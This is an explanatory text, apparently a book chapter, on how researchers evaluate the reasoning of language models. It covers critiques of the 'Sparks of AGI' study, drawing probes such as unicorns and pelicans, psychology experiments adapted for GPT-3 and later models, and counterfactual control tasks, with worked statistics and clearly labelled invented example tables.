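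Bubeck blamed GPT-4's mistakes on the way it generates text. It produces one word after another without a plan, and once it has written a mistake, it continues from text that includes the mistake. He considered this a very serious limitation, especially for mathematics.

GPT-4 also failed to solve a Sudoku, played tic-tac-toe badly, and made mistakes adding two numbers, although it could solve some olympiad problems. Lee described the system as "both smarter and dumber than any person you have ever met". When asked where the McDonald's at Seattle's airport was, it confidently named gate C2, but the right answer was B3. Invented details in a summary were easier to deal with, because a second GPT-4 session could usually spot them when given the original text.

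### What the critics objected to

Melanie Mitchell told Eisenstein that the experiments were not reproducible, because it was unclear which version of GPT-4 the team had tested or how OpenAI had trained it. The team had used an early version, before OpenAI trained it to avoid hate speech and other unwanted output. Microsoft said that the public version was less powerful, according to *Microsoft says new AI shows signs of human reasoning*, Khaleej Times' reprint of a New York Times article. An outsider who got a worse unicorn drawing couldn't tell whether the team had been lucky or the model had changed. The AI researcher Gary Marcus added that nobody could seriously test the claim of general intelligence without access to the training data, because they couldn't tell which questions were new to GPT-4.

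Another objection is that the people judging the answers may see a mind behind fluent text when there is none. In 1966 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum created ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by picking out keywords and filling in templates. Such a program can turn "I am unhappy" into "How long have you been unhappy?" without representing unhappiness in any way. Some users still talked to ELIZA as though it were a person, and researchers call this tendency the ELIZA effect.

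Ronen Eldan, a mathematician on the Microsoft team, knew from experience how little it can take to seem to understand mathematics. When a mathematics professor described his current research to Eldan and his wife, a psychologist, she replied with a phrase she had picked up from Eldan, "Oh, you're basically looking at the Johnson graph." She happened to be right, and the professor took her for a mathematician. Eldan had assumed that language models also repeated phrases without understanding them, until long mathematical conversations with GPT-4 changed his mind. His change of mind is some evidence that GPT-4 understood the mathematics, because bluffing through many such conversations is much harder than getting one remark right. But it rests on his own impression, and he had no comparison to check it against.

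Bubeck and Mitchell disagree about the value of open-ended probing as evidence. Bubeck considers being able to hold a discussion, explain oneself and respond "really of the essence of intelligence". Mitchell thinks that interacting with a program and forming an impression is clearly not a robust way to evaluate it.

Striking examples can also mislead when researchers select them from a larger number. Suppose a model without some ability still produces an impressive answer 5% of the time. A team that tries 200 questions will have about ten impressive answers to show. To judge any of them, a reader needs to know how many questions the team tried and how often the model did as well when asked again. Kamar herself said that GPT-4's behaviours were "not always consistent". Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University thought companies were using the research paper format for publicity, and he pointed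 out that "Sparks of AGI" admits in its introduction that its approach is subjective and informal.

The study also had few control conditions. Mitchell (2023), in *How do we know how smart AI systems are?*, reports that GPT-4 "failed badly" on her own version of the stacking question. According to Heaven (2023), in *Large language models aren't people*, Mitchell asked for a stack made of a toothpick, a bowl of pudding, a glass of water and a marshmallow. GPT-4's answer was to stick the toothpick in the pudding, put the marshmallow on the toothpick, and balance the full glass on the marshmallow, followed by a warning that the stack might not be very stable.

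That answer makes it hard to believe that GPT-4 reliably understood how objects support one another. But Mitchell's example has some of the faults she found in the original. It is a single question, and she may have put it to a weaker version of the model. Together, the two answers mainly show the need to ask many such questions.

Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues (2024) make a related point in *Position* about language models' internal representations. Researchers had found that these representations correlate with facts about the outside world, and some took this as a sign of human-like intelligence. Altmeyer and colleagues looked for similar correlations in much simpler systems, including random projections, which involve no learning, and argue that such "sparks" are spurious. Their experiments do not concern the unicorn drawing, but the same reasoning applies to it. Before treating a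 result as a sign of intelligence, a researcher should check whether a system that nobody considers intelligent also produces it.

### Exploring and confirming

The defence of open-ended probing is that it finds abilities no prepared test anticipates, such as drawing a unicorn. When Bubeck told Kamar that GPT-4 could make pictures, she replied that it took in text and put out text, and asked what he could mean. Nobody would have put a drawing test in a benchmark for a text model. Some critics accepted that the study had found something. In Wired's *Some Glimpse AGI in ChatGPT. Others Call It a Mirage* (2023), the computer scientist Talia Ringer said that the study "shows some interesting phenomena and then makes some really over-the-top claims".

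Exploratory research looks for something worth testing, while confirmatory research tests a claim fixed beforehand, using observations other than those that suggested it. The unicorn drawing can't serve both purposes, because the team singled it out for being so good, and its quality is therefore no further evidence. The Sparks study was worth doing as exploration, and it turned up both abilities and weaknesses that deserved proper tests. But "undeniable evidence" of reasoning is a confirmatory conclusion, and the study had not done the confirmatory testing needed to support it.

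In *INTUIT*, Prunty, O'Flynn and colleagues took a confirmatory approach to testing the kind of common sense that the egg and cat questions were meant to probe. They used a program to generate many short stories about physical and social situations, then asked four OpenAI models and 147 people questions about them. The people generally did better than the models, which included GPT-4o and o3-mini. Newer models have since far surpassed those two.

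### Turning the unicorn into an experiment

An experimenter studying how GPT-4 placed the unicorn's horn would first list the rival explanations. GPT-4 may have worked out from the code which shape was which part of the animal. It may have remembered similar code and copied the horn's position from it. Or it may have followed a crude rule, such as putting the horn on the highest shape.

A program generates code that draws familiar animals from simple shapes, varying the sizes and proportions. It omits comments that label the parts and shuffles the lines of code where their order doesn't affect the picture. It removes one random part from each drawing, such as a tail, ear, wing or horn. It leaves 100 drawings upright and turns another 100 by random angles, so the head may end up at the bottom. The model gets each drawing in a new session, along with the names of the animal and the missing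 part.

The comparison model is a lookup program that finds the most similar drawing in a large collection and copies the missing part from it, so it can succeed only by memory. Two people score the finished pictures by whether the part is in the right place and points the right way. They don't know which system produced each picture, and some of the pictures are untouched originals, included to check that the scorers recognize a correct one.

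Working out the parts should help about equally with upright and turned drawings, while a remembered position or a rule about the highest shape should often fail on the turned ones. The experimenter therefore bases the verdict on the turned drawings. If the model gets a share *p*₁ of *n* turned drawings right and the lookup program gets *p*₂, an approximate 95% interval for the difference is

*p*₁ − *p*₂ ± 1.96 √((*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))/*n*).

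The experimenter might decide beforehand to accept the claim that the model works out the parts if the whole interval is above 20 percentage points, reject it if the whole interval is below 20, and test more drawings otherwise. The scores in this table are invented.

| Language model, of 100 turned drawings | Lookup program, of 100 | Interval for the difference | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84 right | 40 right | 32 to 56 points | Accept |
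| 60 right | 40 right | 6 to 34 points | Test more drawings |
| 45 right | 40 right | −9 to 19 points | Reject |

The threshold of 20 points is arbitrary, but fixing it in advance stops the experimenter from choosing one that suits the result. The upright drawings help check whether a model is just bad at writing TikZ, since it may then fail on those as well. A model that passes has shown it can find the parts of an animal in a list of shapes. This is a much narrower claim than "reasoning is happening", but the evidence for it would be much stronger than one drawing of a horn.

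### What later models can do

Models have since overcome most of the weaknesses that Bubeck described. A reasoning model can work on the digit puzzle by trying each digit in its trace and dropping the ones that fail, which GPT-4 could not do. In 2023 Bubeck named the discovery of new mathematics as something that GPT-4 clearly had not achieved. He wondered what people would make of it if GPT-5 proved the Riemann hypothesis in Lean with concepts that no human could understand, and suggested that this kind of question might be the real test of intelligence. Mowshowitz mentions a Lean proof of the hypothesis in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, and that proof came in November 2026.

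Planning has improved too, though scores depend on how testers run the model. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive games whose rules the player has to discover. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) notes on his blog that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it with the standard set-up and 99.9% with one made by OpenAI, which carries the model's reasoning over from one request to the next. Models still make confident mistakes, as GPT-6 Astra did when it misread an experiment for Epoch AI.

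### Unicorns and pelicans

People still use informal drawing probes to get a quick impression of a new model. *GPT Unicorn*, by the programmer adamkdean, had GPT-4 draw a new unicorn every day to see whether the model was changing. *Unicorn-Test*, by brsolo, collects unicorns drawn by models that anyone can download. According to brsolo, it is not a good test, but it may be better than the alternatives because it is too silly for anyone to game.

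In the most popular of these probes, Willison (2024, *Pelicans on a bicycle*) asked 16 models to write code for a picture of a pelican riding a bicycle. He chose the subject because he was fairly sure that no such files existed for a model to learn from, and he has used the prompt on new models ever since. The drawings are now far better than the 2023 unicorn. In October 2026, Gemini 4 Argon produced an accurate bicycle with spokes, a pelican with a foot on each pedal, and a fish in the basket. The prompt has also revealed problems that Willison wasn't looking for. At its highest reasoning setting, Claude Fable 5.2 used 128,000 tokens thinking about the pelican and ran out before drawing anything.

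By 2026 the pelican was so well known that people suspected AI companies of training their models to draw it. In *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?*, Castillo (2026) tested this with 48 prompts, each combining one of eight animals with one of six vehicles. He ran each prompt three times on seven models, each from a different company, and had another model score the 1,008 drawings. If a company had trained its model to draw a pelican riding a bicycle, the model should have drawn pelicans, bicycles or the two together better than expected from its other drawings.

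Castillo found little sign of this. The pelican on a bicycle ranked 42nd of the 48 combinations. Since some scenes are harder to draw than others, he also estimated how much each company's model gained on pelicans, on bicycles and on the combination, compared with the average model. One of these 21 estimates was statistically significant at the 5% level, about what chance would produce (21 × 0.05 ≈ 1). All 21 pictures of the pelican on a bicycle faced right, but this is weak evidence of memorization because 20 of the 21 antelopes on scooters did too.

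The test could have missed a small advantage, because the estimates were uncertain by about 0.6 points on a five-point scale. It also couldn't detect whether a company had trained its model on drawings of every kind. Castillo's experiment, which cost about $80, relied on a single AI judge made by the same company as one of the models it scored. Castillo did not check whether the judge would give the same picture the same score twice. Willison (2026), in a note on the experiment, praised it and called his own test "deeply unscientific". He had sometimes checked for special training by asking for other animals on other vehicles, but never so systematically.

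## Adapting a human experiment for a model

An evaluator who wants a controlled test can adapt one of the many experiments psychologists have published on reasoning and decision-making. Psychologists designed these for people who look at a screen and press keys, so running one on a language model means turning it into text. The evaluator also has to settle questions that don't come up with people, such as how random the model's answers should be, and whether to treat a thousand answers from one model as coming from one participant or a thousand.

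### Vignettes and trial-by-trial tasks

A vignette, a short written scenario followed by a question, is already text, so the evaluator can put it straight into a prompt. In a trial-by-trial task, a program describes the situation, asks the model to choose, adds the choice and its outcome to the text, and sends the longer text back for the next choice. The model can therefore read in the prompt that a slot machine gave 47 points last time, which a person would have to remember.

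If a program draws a task's numbers at random just before the test, a model can't have memorized the right choices, as it may have done with the answer to a famous vignette. It may still have read about the experiment and the best strategy for it. A trial-by-trial task also yields many choices under known conditions, which a psychologist can use to work out what the participant was responding to.

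### Twelve vignettes for GPT-3

Binz and Schulz used both formats in their study of GPT-3. They began with twelve vignettes from well-known experiments and scored each answer on whether it was correct and whether a person might have given it. An answer counted as human-like if it was correct or a mistake that people commonly make.

In the Linda problem, people read about Linda, an outspoken woman who has taken part in anti-nuclear demonstrations, and judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. They tend to choose the second, which can't be more likely because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. When Binz and Schulz gave the problem to GPT-3, they added a third option that was neither correct nor tempting, in which Linda belonged to the NRA, the American gun-rights organization. GPT-3 also chose the feminist bank teller.

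It did better on the cab problem. In a city where 85% of cabs are green and 15% are blue, a witness who is right 80% of the time says that the cab in an accident was blue. The probability that it really was blue is

(0.15 × 0.80)/(0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.20) = 0.12/0.29 ≈ 0.41.

People often neglect how rare blue cabs are. GPT-3 answered 0.4.

In Wason's card selection task, people see four cards marked A, K, 4 and 7, and choose which ones to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one face has an even number on the other. The correct choices are A, which might have an odd number on the back, and 7, which might have a vowel. Most people pick A and 4, but nothing on the back of the 4 could break the rule. GPT-3 picked A and 7. But according to the list of prompts in Binz and Schulz's preprint, its question mistakenly said that each card had a number on one side and a coloured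 patch on the other. A model that had already been trained on the puzzle would be expected to give the textbook answer even to this garbled version.

GPT-3 answered six of the twelve vignettes correctly, and all twelve answers counted as human-like. Chance could explain some of the human-like answers, because a program choosing at random among the three Linda options would give one two times out of three. Binz and Schulz then altered some of the vignettes.

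| Vignette | Change | GPT-3's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wason's cards | The cards are listed as 4, 7, A and K | A and K | A and 7 |
| Cab problem | The question asks for the probability that the cab was black | 0.2 | 0, because all the cabs are green or blue |
| Bat and ball | The bat costs $1.00 more than "the bat" | $0.10 | None, because the statement is impossible |
| Lethal and harmless pills | The same logic, with coloured objects that make a box sound | Contradicts itself | Removing a harmless object changes nothing |

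The reordered cards are the strongest evidence, because the puzzle was the same and anyone who had reasoned out the first answer would have given it again. The bat is weaker evidence, because people might well miss the second bat too. They often overlook a wrong word in a familiar question. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, they tend to say two, although the Ark was Noah's.

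In *Toward Best Research Practices in AI Psychology*, Ivanova (2024) offers 14 recommendations for such studies, including avoiding famous test items even in slightly altered form. She also advises evaluators to list the other ways a model could reach the right answer and to build a control condition for each. Her main example is the Winograd Schema Challenge, which asks, for instance, what is too small if the trophy doesn't fit into the suitcase "because it's too small". By 2020 models scored over 90%, but some items had given the answer away through associations between words, such as "racecar" and "fast". Models still scored above chance when researchers removed any basis for an answer by deleting half of each sentence or the names of the two objects.

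### The Cognitive Reflection Test

Three of GPT-3's twelve vignettes came from the Cognitive Reflection Test, or CRT, a set of puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the best known, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Most people think at once of 10 cents for the ball. But if the ball costs *b*, the bat costs *b* + 1.00, so

*b* + (*b* + 1.00) = 1.10, which gives 2*b* = 0.10 and *b* = 0.05.

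If the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. Psychologists read the tempting answer as a sign that someone went with a first impression without checking it. GPT-3 gave the tempting answer to all three puzzles.

Three famous puzzles are too few for statistics, and their solutions are widely available online. Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023), in *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, therefore used 150 new puzzles, 50 modelled on each original. An earlier version of the study, *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022), includes examples. If a potato and a camera cost $1.40 together and the potato costs $1 more than the camera, the camera costs 20 cents. If 7 people tailor 7 jackets in 7 hours, 4 people tailor 4 jackets in 7 hours. If a group of refugees doubles every day and is complete after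 22 days, it was half complete after 21 days. The intuitive but wrong answers are 40 cents, 4 hours and 11 days.

They gave the puzzles to ten OpenAI models and 455 people.

| Test-taker | Correct | Tempting error | Other error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (davinci-003) | 5% | 80% | 15% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% | 26% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 96% | 0% | 4% |
| People | 38% | 55% | 7% |

The two weaker versions of GPT-3 that scored 15% show why accuracy alone is a poor guide. All but one of their correct answers were to puzzles like the one about jackets, which a model can get right by repeating the number that appears most often. The strongest GPT-3 models gave the tempting wrong answer more often than the weaker ones, because a model has to partly understand a puzzle to make that mistake.

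The ChatGPT models usually wrote out their working, and Hagendorff and colleagues tested whether this explained their success. They found that written working helped, but the newer models mostly didn't need it. When GPT-3 was told to use algebra, its tempting wrong answers fell from 80% to 29%, but other errors rose from 15% to 43% and only 28% of its answers were right. When the ChatGPT models had to answer briefly without explanation, ChatGPT-3.5 did about as well as before and ChatGPT-4's score fell only from 95% to 88%.

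The models may have learned the pattern instead. GPT-3's accuracy rose from 2% to 92% on the jacket puzzles after it saw two solved examples, and from 12% to 92% on the doubling puzzles after seven. On the bat-and-ball type, it rose from zero to 78% after 30 examples. All 50 puzzles of that type have the answer (total − stated difference)/2, so a model that has learned to subtract and then halve can solve them without setting up an equation. In effect, the 150 puzzles are three puzzles with new nouns and numbers. The study also included 50 trick questions like the one about Moses, which are much more varied. ChatGPT-4 got 88% of these right, against 18% for GPT-3, which makes it harder to attribute the whole improvement to three memorized patterns.

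In *Do Large Language Models reason like us?*, Yax and colleagues made a similar comparison by giving people and several generations of OpenAI models new versions of the CRT and the Linda problem, presented in the same way to both. The oldest models gave no sensible answers, the middle ones made human-like errors, and ChatGPT and GPT-4 did better than people. But the questions hardest for people were not always the hardest for the models, which suggests that the middle models didn't make their errors for the same reasons as people. When they tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 again a few months later, the results had changed, sometimes for the worse.

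### Choosing between gambles

Binz and Schulz moved on to trial-by-trial tasks because they couldn't tell from the vignettes whether GPT-3 was reasoning or repeating text from its training data. In the simplest task, the prompt stated the odds and payoffs of two gambles, and GPT-3 chose one. They measured regret, the expected payoff of the better gamble minus that of the chosen one. Over more than 13,000 problems, the largest GPT-3 model did better than chance but worse than people, and the three smaller ones did no better than chance.

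They also compared GPT-3's choices in matched pairs of problems to look for six biases that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had found in people. GPT-3 showed three, including the certainty effect, a preference for guaranteed payoffs even when a gamble is worth slightly more on average. The preprint lists how likely GPT-3 was to choose the gamble in each problem.

| Problem | Riskier option | Safer option | GPT-3 chose the riskier option |
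|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% chance of $2,500, 66% of $2,400, 1% of nothing | $2,400 for certain | 20% |
| 2 | 33% chance of $2,500 | 34% chance of $2,400 | 39% |
| 3 | 80% chance of $4,000 | $3,000 for certain | 28% |
| 4 | 20% chance of $4,000 | 25% chance of $3,000 | 22% |

Problem 2 is problem 1 with a 66% chance of $2,400 removed from both options. The riskier option is worth $9 more on average in each, so someone who cares only about the average should take it both times. GPT-3 avoided it more when the other option was certain. To measure the shift, Binz and Schulz used the log-odds ratio,

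ln[(*p*₂/(1 − *p*₂))/(*p*₁/(1 − *p*₁))],

which is positive when the bias is present. Here it is ln(0.63/0.26), or about 0.9.

Problems 3 and 4 form a pair of the same design, with both chances in problem 4 a quarter of those in problem 3. The ratio for this pair is −0.3, because GPT-3 chose the riskier option slightly less often in problem 4, where neither option was certain. Whether GPT-3 shows the certainty effect therefore depends on which problems the evaluator uses, so a claim about a bias requires testing many pairs with different amounts.

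### Two slot machines

The horizon task tests how people search for information, and it shows best what a trial-by-trial design can reveal. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2021) explain it in *The dynamics of explore–exploit decisions*. A participant plays many short games with two slot machines. In each game one machine pays more on average, but the payouts vary from play to play, with a standard deviation of 8 points. Each game goes as follows:

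1. The experimenter dictates the first four plays. In half the designs the participant tries each machine twice (equal information), and in the others one machine once and the other three times (unequal information).
2. The participant then chooses freely, either once (a short game) or six times (a long game), and knows in advance which it will be.
3. The analysis concentrates on the first free choice.

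In a short game, participants have no reason to try a machine just to learn about it, because the game ends before they can use what they learn. In a long game, exploring can be worthwhile, and participants can do it in two ways. In directed exploration, they deliberately favour the machine they know less about. In random exploration, their choices become more erratic, so they sometimes choose the machine that looks worse.

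Feng and colleagues describe the first free choice with the formula

*p*(left) = 1/(1 + exp(−(Δ*R* + *A*Δ*I* + *B*)/(√2 *σ*))).

Δ*R* is the left machine's average payout so far minus the right machine's. Δ*I* is 1 if the participant knows less about the left machine, −1 if they know less about the right one, and 0 if they have tried both equally. *A* is the bonus, in points, that the participant gives the lesser-known machine. *B* is any habit of choosing the left machine, and *σ* is how erratic the choices are.

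Suppose one machine has paid 4 points less than the other on average. In the unequal games, it is also the one that the participant has tried only once. With *B* = 0, the formula gives these chances of choosing it:

| Invented participant | Unequal information | Equal information |
|---|---|---|
| Short game (*A* = 0, *σ* = 4) | 33% | 33% |
| Long game, directed exploration only (*A* = 8, *σ* = 4) | 67% | 33% |
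| Long game, random exploration only (*A* = 0, *σ* = 8) | 41% | 41% |
| Long game, both (*A* = 8, *σ* = 8) | 59% | 41% |

With equal information, Δ*I* is 0 and so is the bonus, so only more noise can make the participant choose the worse-looking machine more often in long games. The task needs both conditions because, with unequal information alone, a rise from 33% to 41% could come from a small bonus or from more noise. In people, both *A* and *σ* are larger in long games.

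Binz and Schulz rewrote the task as a visit to a casino and ran 3,200 games with GPT-3. Its average regret was 2.72 per choice, compared with 3.24 for people. But the length of the game had no significant effect on GPT-3's first free choice in either condition, so it showed no sign of exploring when that was useful. With unequal information, it was strongly biased towards the machine it had already seen more often. Binz and Schulz suggest in the preprint that this bias came partly from GPT-3's training to predict text, in which a phrase that has just appeared is likely to appear again.

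GPT-3 could beat people without exploring because exploring loses points at first, and six choices are too few to make up the loss. Suppose an explorer loses 6 points on the first free choice and 2 on each later one, while a player who never explores loses 2.5 every time. After six choices the explorer has lost 16 points and the other player only 15. Their losses are equal after eight choices, and the explorer is ahead from then on. Similarly, in the real long games, people began with higher regret than GPT-3, improved more, and ended with slightly lower regret, though this final difference was not significant.

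An evaluator who looked only at the average would have concluded that GPT-3 was better than people at searching for information. In a longer game, or one with no dictated plays at the start, GPT-3 might have lost its lead because of its lack of exploration.

### Spaceships and wine casks

The next task tests whether a participant plans or repeats what has worked. In each round, the participant picks a spaceship to planet X or planet Y. The ship lands on the chosen planet 70% of the time and on the other one 30% of the time. The participant then trades with one of two aliens on that planet, who may hand over treasure. Suppose someone picks the ship to X, lands on Y, and finds treasure. A participant who repeats rewarded actions will pick the ship to X again, while one who takes the landing odds into account will pick the ship to Y, because it is more likely to return to the planet where the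 treasure was. Psychologists call the second strategy model-based, and people mix the two.

Binz and Schulz ran 200 games of 20 rounds each. GPT-3 became less likely to take the same ship again after an accidental landing with treasure, and more likely to take it again after one without treasure. Both changes are signs of the model-based strategy. When the researchers replaced the spaceships with a musician on a magic carpet, the first change persisted, but the second was no longer significant. On the CRT, by contrast, GPT-3 seemed to answer without deliberation, so either test alone would have given a misleading picture of whether it deliberates.

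The causal task was about chemicals in wine casks. GPT-3 read which of three substances, A, B and C, were present in each of 20 casks, and then how they were related. It had to predict how many of 20 new casks would contain C, after either finding B in them or adding B by hand. The correct answer depends on the causal structure:

- If A causes both B and C, finding B suggests that A is there and that C is therefore likely. Adding B by hand says nothing about A, so it shouldn't change the prediction.
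- If B causes A and A causes C, B leads to C either way, so finding it and adding it should give the same prediction.

With the first structure, GPT-3 got most of the predictions right, although it didn't lower its estimate of C when B was absent. It gave exactly the same predictions with the second structure, where they were wrong. It had not used the causal information, and its earlier success was probably luck. If Binz and Schulz had tested only the first structure, they could have reported that GPT-3 understood the difference between observing and intervening.

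### Wording, order and temperature

An experiment can be rewritten as a prompt in many ways. Binz and Schulz tested how much the wording mattered by running the horizon task in twelve versions, which combined two cover stories, three currencies and two ways of labelling the options. GPT-3 beat people in eleven of them and never explored more in long games than in short ones. But in some versions about investing money, it favoured the better-known option even more strongly, perhaps because people often write cautiously about investments.

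Researchers have not yet settled on a standard procedure for such experiments. In *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, de Langis, Park and colleagues (2025) propose one that emphasizes collecting a model's responses robustly. They used it to repeat five classic experiments and to draw up a cognitive profile of several leading models. Robustness matters because a single wording can give a misleading result. Binz and Schulz tried twelve wordings of the gambling task. Performance varied little overall, but GPT-3 did not do significantly better than chance with two of them. An evaluator who had used only one of those two might have concluded that GPT-3 couldn't do the task.

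It is also more efficient to spread the runs over many wordings. If a model's accuracy varies between wordings with a standard deviation of *s*, and an evaluator runs *k* wordings *m* times each, the standard error of the average is about

√(*s*²/*k* + *p*(1 − *p*)/(*km*)),

where *p* is the overall accuracy. Take *s* = 10 percentage points and *p* = 50%. With 300 runs of one wording, the standard error is about 10 points. With 10 runs of each of 30 wordings, it is 3.4 points for the same cost. Extra runs of one wording can't reduce the uncertainty about the others.

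The order of the options needs similar care, because a model may favor whichever comes first. The standard remedy is to present every question in both orders and average the results, as Binz and Schulz did with the paired gambles. Ivanova adds that a prompt's dialect, capitalization and punctuation can affect the answers, since a model may imitate the kind of person who writes that way. She also asks evaluators to give people and models the same instructions and amount of practice.

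Temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are, should depend on the research question. At temperature 0, a model that slightly prefers one option will choose it every time, so its preference can look much stronger than it is. This does little harm when there is one right answer and the evaluator wants the model's best guess, but it matters when the model is compared with a group of people whose answers vary. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) found that in experiments on business decisions, the models' answers clustered on a few options while people's were widely spread. Raising the temperature spread the models' answers out, but high settings also produced more unusable output, and the comparison with people covered only the successful runs.

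A higher temperature doesn't make a model explore sensibly either. *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (2025) tested models on a game where players combine elements to create new ones. At higher temperatures the models tried more new combinations, but most of these produced nothing, and the models still played very differently from people. In terms of the horizon task, raising the temperature adds noise but can't add the bonus for a lesser-known option.

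### What counts as one participant

Human experiments sample participants from a population, and researchers use statistics to estimate how far the results should hold for other people. With a model, the evaluator has to decide what counts as a participant. *MacBehaviour* (Duan, Li and Cai, 2024), a software package for such experiments, treats each conversation as one. The evaluator can run many trials in one conversation, as most human experiments do with each participant, or start a new conversation for every trial. Duan and colleagues recommend running many trials per conversation to copy a human experiment closely or to study how earlier trials affect later ones. Starting a new conversation for every trial prevents the model from copying its earlier answers, but it won't work for the horizon task, where the participant has to learn from earlier results.

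Binz and Schulz described their 3,200 games as equivalent to ten participants. But their statistical comparison of the 2.72 with the 3.24 has 38,878 degrees of freedom, so it treated every choice as an independent observation. Choices by the same person or the same model aren't independent, so the difference is less certain than the test implies. Binz and Schulz also asked whether GPT-3 should count as one participant or many, since it is a single model trained on the writing of many people.

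The right sample depends on what the evaluator wants to generalize about. More runs of GPT-3 give a better estimate of what GPT-3 does, but not of what other language models do. To generalize about language models, the evaluator has to treat each model as a participant and test many of them. Ivanova asks researchers to report the date of the test and all the settings, because a company may update or withdraw its model. For questions of basic science, she prefers models that anyone can download and keep, but she accepts that companies' models deserve testing because people use them.

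### Thirty-five models in the laboratory

Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues (2024), in *CogBench*, treated models as participants in this way. They gave 35 models seven trial-by-trial experiments, including the horizon task and the spaceships. Besides performance, they calculated ten measures of behaviour, such as directed exploration and willingness to take risks. They put every score on a scale where 0 is the result of choosing at random and 1 is the average person's result:

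(model's score − random score)/(human score − random score).

Of the seven well-known models reported in detail, six did better than people on the horizon task and nearly all lacked human-like exploration, so GPT-3's result wasn't unique to that model. On the spaceship task, GPT-4 was significantly more model-based than people.

In another experiment, participants earned more with each pump of an imaginary balloon but got nothing if it burst. The models tended either to take no risks or to pump until the balloon burst. Two versions of Llama 2 had the same performance score even though one was extremely cautious and the other extremely reckless.

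With 35 models, Coda-Forno and colleagues could also examine which features of a model are associated with which behaviour. They grouped related models in the analysis because many were variants of the same original and so weren't independent participants. Larger models performed better. Models with further training on human judgements behaved more like people. On a two-dimensional map of the ten measures, they were about twice as close to people as the other models were, but in the original ten measures their distance to people was only 11.7% smaller. The second figure is more trustworthy because reducing ten dimensions to two distorts distances.

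### Reasoning models at the slot machines

All these results come from models without a long reasoning trace. Reasoning models have made some of the tests obsolete. ChatGPT-4 already solved 96% of the new CRT puzzles in 2023, so the CRT can barely distinguish between later models.

Slot-machine tasks are still informative. *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (2025) ran them on several models, with and without a reasoning mode. Without it, most of the models explored too much, the opposite of GPT-3's fault, and changing the temperature didn't systematically alter their strategy. With it, their regret came close to that of a standard algorithm called UCB. This algorithm always picks the option with the highest value of

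average payout + *c*√(ln *t*/*n*),

where *t* is the number of plays so far, *n* is how often it has tried that option, and *c* is a constant. The second term is a bonus for lesser-known options, so UCB is a form of directed exploration.

Reasoning models can evidently balance exploring and exploiting well, but they may do so by recognizing a slot-machine problem from its wording and applying the upper confidence bound (UCB) rule, which is in many textbooks. Generating the payouts randomly prevents a model from memorizing the answers but not from recalling the method. An evaluator could test for this by presenting the same task as an unfamiliar story, such as choosing between two wells whose water levels change, and seeing whether the model still explores.

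Experiments on reasoning models also require more runs. With GPT-3, Binz and Schulz could read the probability of each choice directly from the network after a single prompt. A reasoning model's choice depends on the trace it writes before answering, which can vary between runs, so the evaluator has to run the prompt many times and count the answers. If the model makes a choice 30% of the time, estimating that rate to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence takes about 320 runs (1.96² × 0.3 × 0.7/0.05²).

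## Changing the questions to see what the model relies on

In the slot-machine task, a model that works out when to explore makes the same choices as one that recalls a textbook rule, so more runs can't show which strategy a model used. The evaluator needs a version of the task on which the two strategies lead to different choices. Pfungst found such a version for Hans when he used questions whose answers the questioner did not know.

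### Items on which two strategies disagree

To build a control condition, the evaluator names a rival strategy and looks for items where that strategy and the ability under test give different answers. Suppose a model adds two-digit numbers correctly, but may only have memorized many base-10 sums. The evaluator can ask for 35 + 27 in base 9, where a carry happens at nine instead of ten. Five plus seven is one nine plus three, so the last digit is 3. The first digit is 3 + 2 + 1 = 6, so the answer is 63. A model that recites the base-10 sum will write 62.

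*Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) introduced the term "counterfactual tasks" for problems like this, which change a condition that people usually take for granted. It tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2 on arithmetic in base 9 and on altered versions of deduction, programming, drawing and other tasks. The models did worse than under the usual conditions but mostly better than chance. Evidently, some of what they had learned applied to the changed tasks, but they also relied on habits suited only to the usual conditions.

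Researchers on animal behaviour have long used such controls. *Position: Principles of Animal Cognition to Improve LLM Evaluations* (Rane, Kirkman and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1967 experiment in which chimpanzees saw a picture and, after a delay, had to pick the same picture from several. They were right over 90% of the time, but control conditions showed that they had learned 17 separate rules about what to choose in which situation, rather than a general rule for matching pictures. In a similar experiment, pigeons memorized the right choices when there were only 24 pictures and switched to a general matching rule when there were up to 768. A small set of items can therefore encourage a subject to memorize answers even when it is capable of learning the rule.

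### Comparing the model's drop with people's

A lower score on altered items may only mean that they are harder. To check, the evaluator gives both versions to people as well and compares the two drops:

*D* = (*M*ₒ − *M*ₐ) − (*H*ₒ − *H*ₐ),

where *M* is the model's score, *H* is the human score, and the subscripts stand for original and altered items. The scores in this table are invented.

| Model, original → altered | People, original → altered | *D* | Likely reading |
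|---|---|---|---|
| 90% → 50% | 80% → 78% | 38 points | The model relied on something that the change removed |
| 90% → 60% | 80% → 50% | 0 points | The altered items are harder for everyone |
| 90% → 88% | 80% → 79% | 1 point | The model did not need what the change removed |

If each of the four scores *p* comes from *n* independent answers, an approximate 95% interval is

*D* ± 1.96 √(Σ *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*),

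where the sum runs over the four scores. With 200 answers for each score, the first row gives an interval of about 27 to 49 points.

*D* can mislead when the model and the people start from very different scores. Suppose a model falls from 95% to 85% and people fall from 60% to 50%. Both lost 10 points, so *D* is zero. But the model's odds of being right fell from 19:1 to less than 6:1, while people's fell from 3:2 to 1:1. Measured by odds, the change hurt the model more than twice as much.

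A large *D* also doesn't show that the model lacks the ability altogether. In the first row, the model still solves half of the altered items. If guessing rarely succeeds, it must be solving many of them by a method that still works after the change.

### The dispute over letter strings

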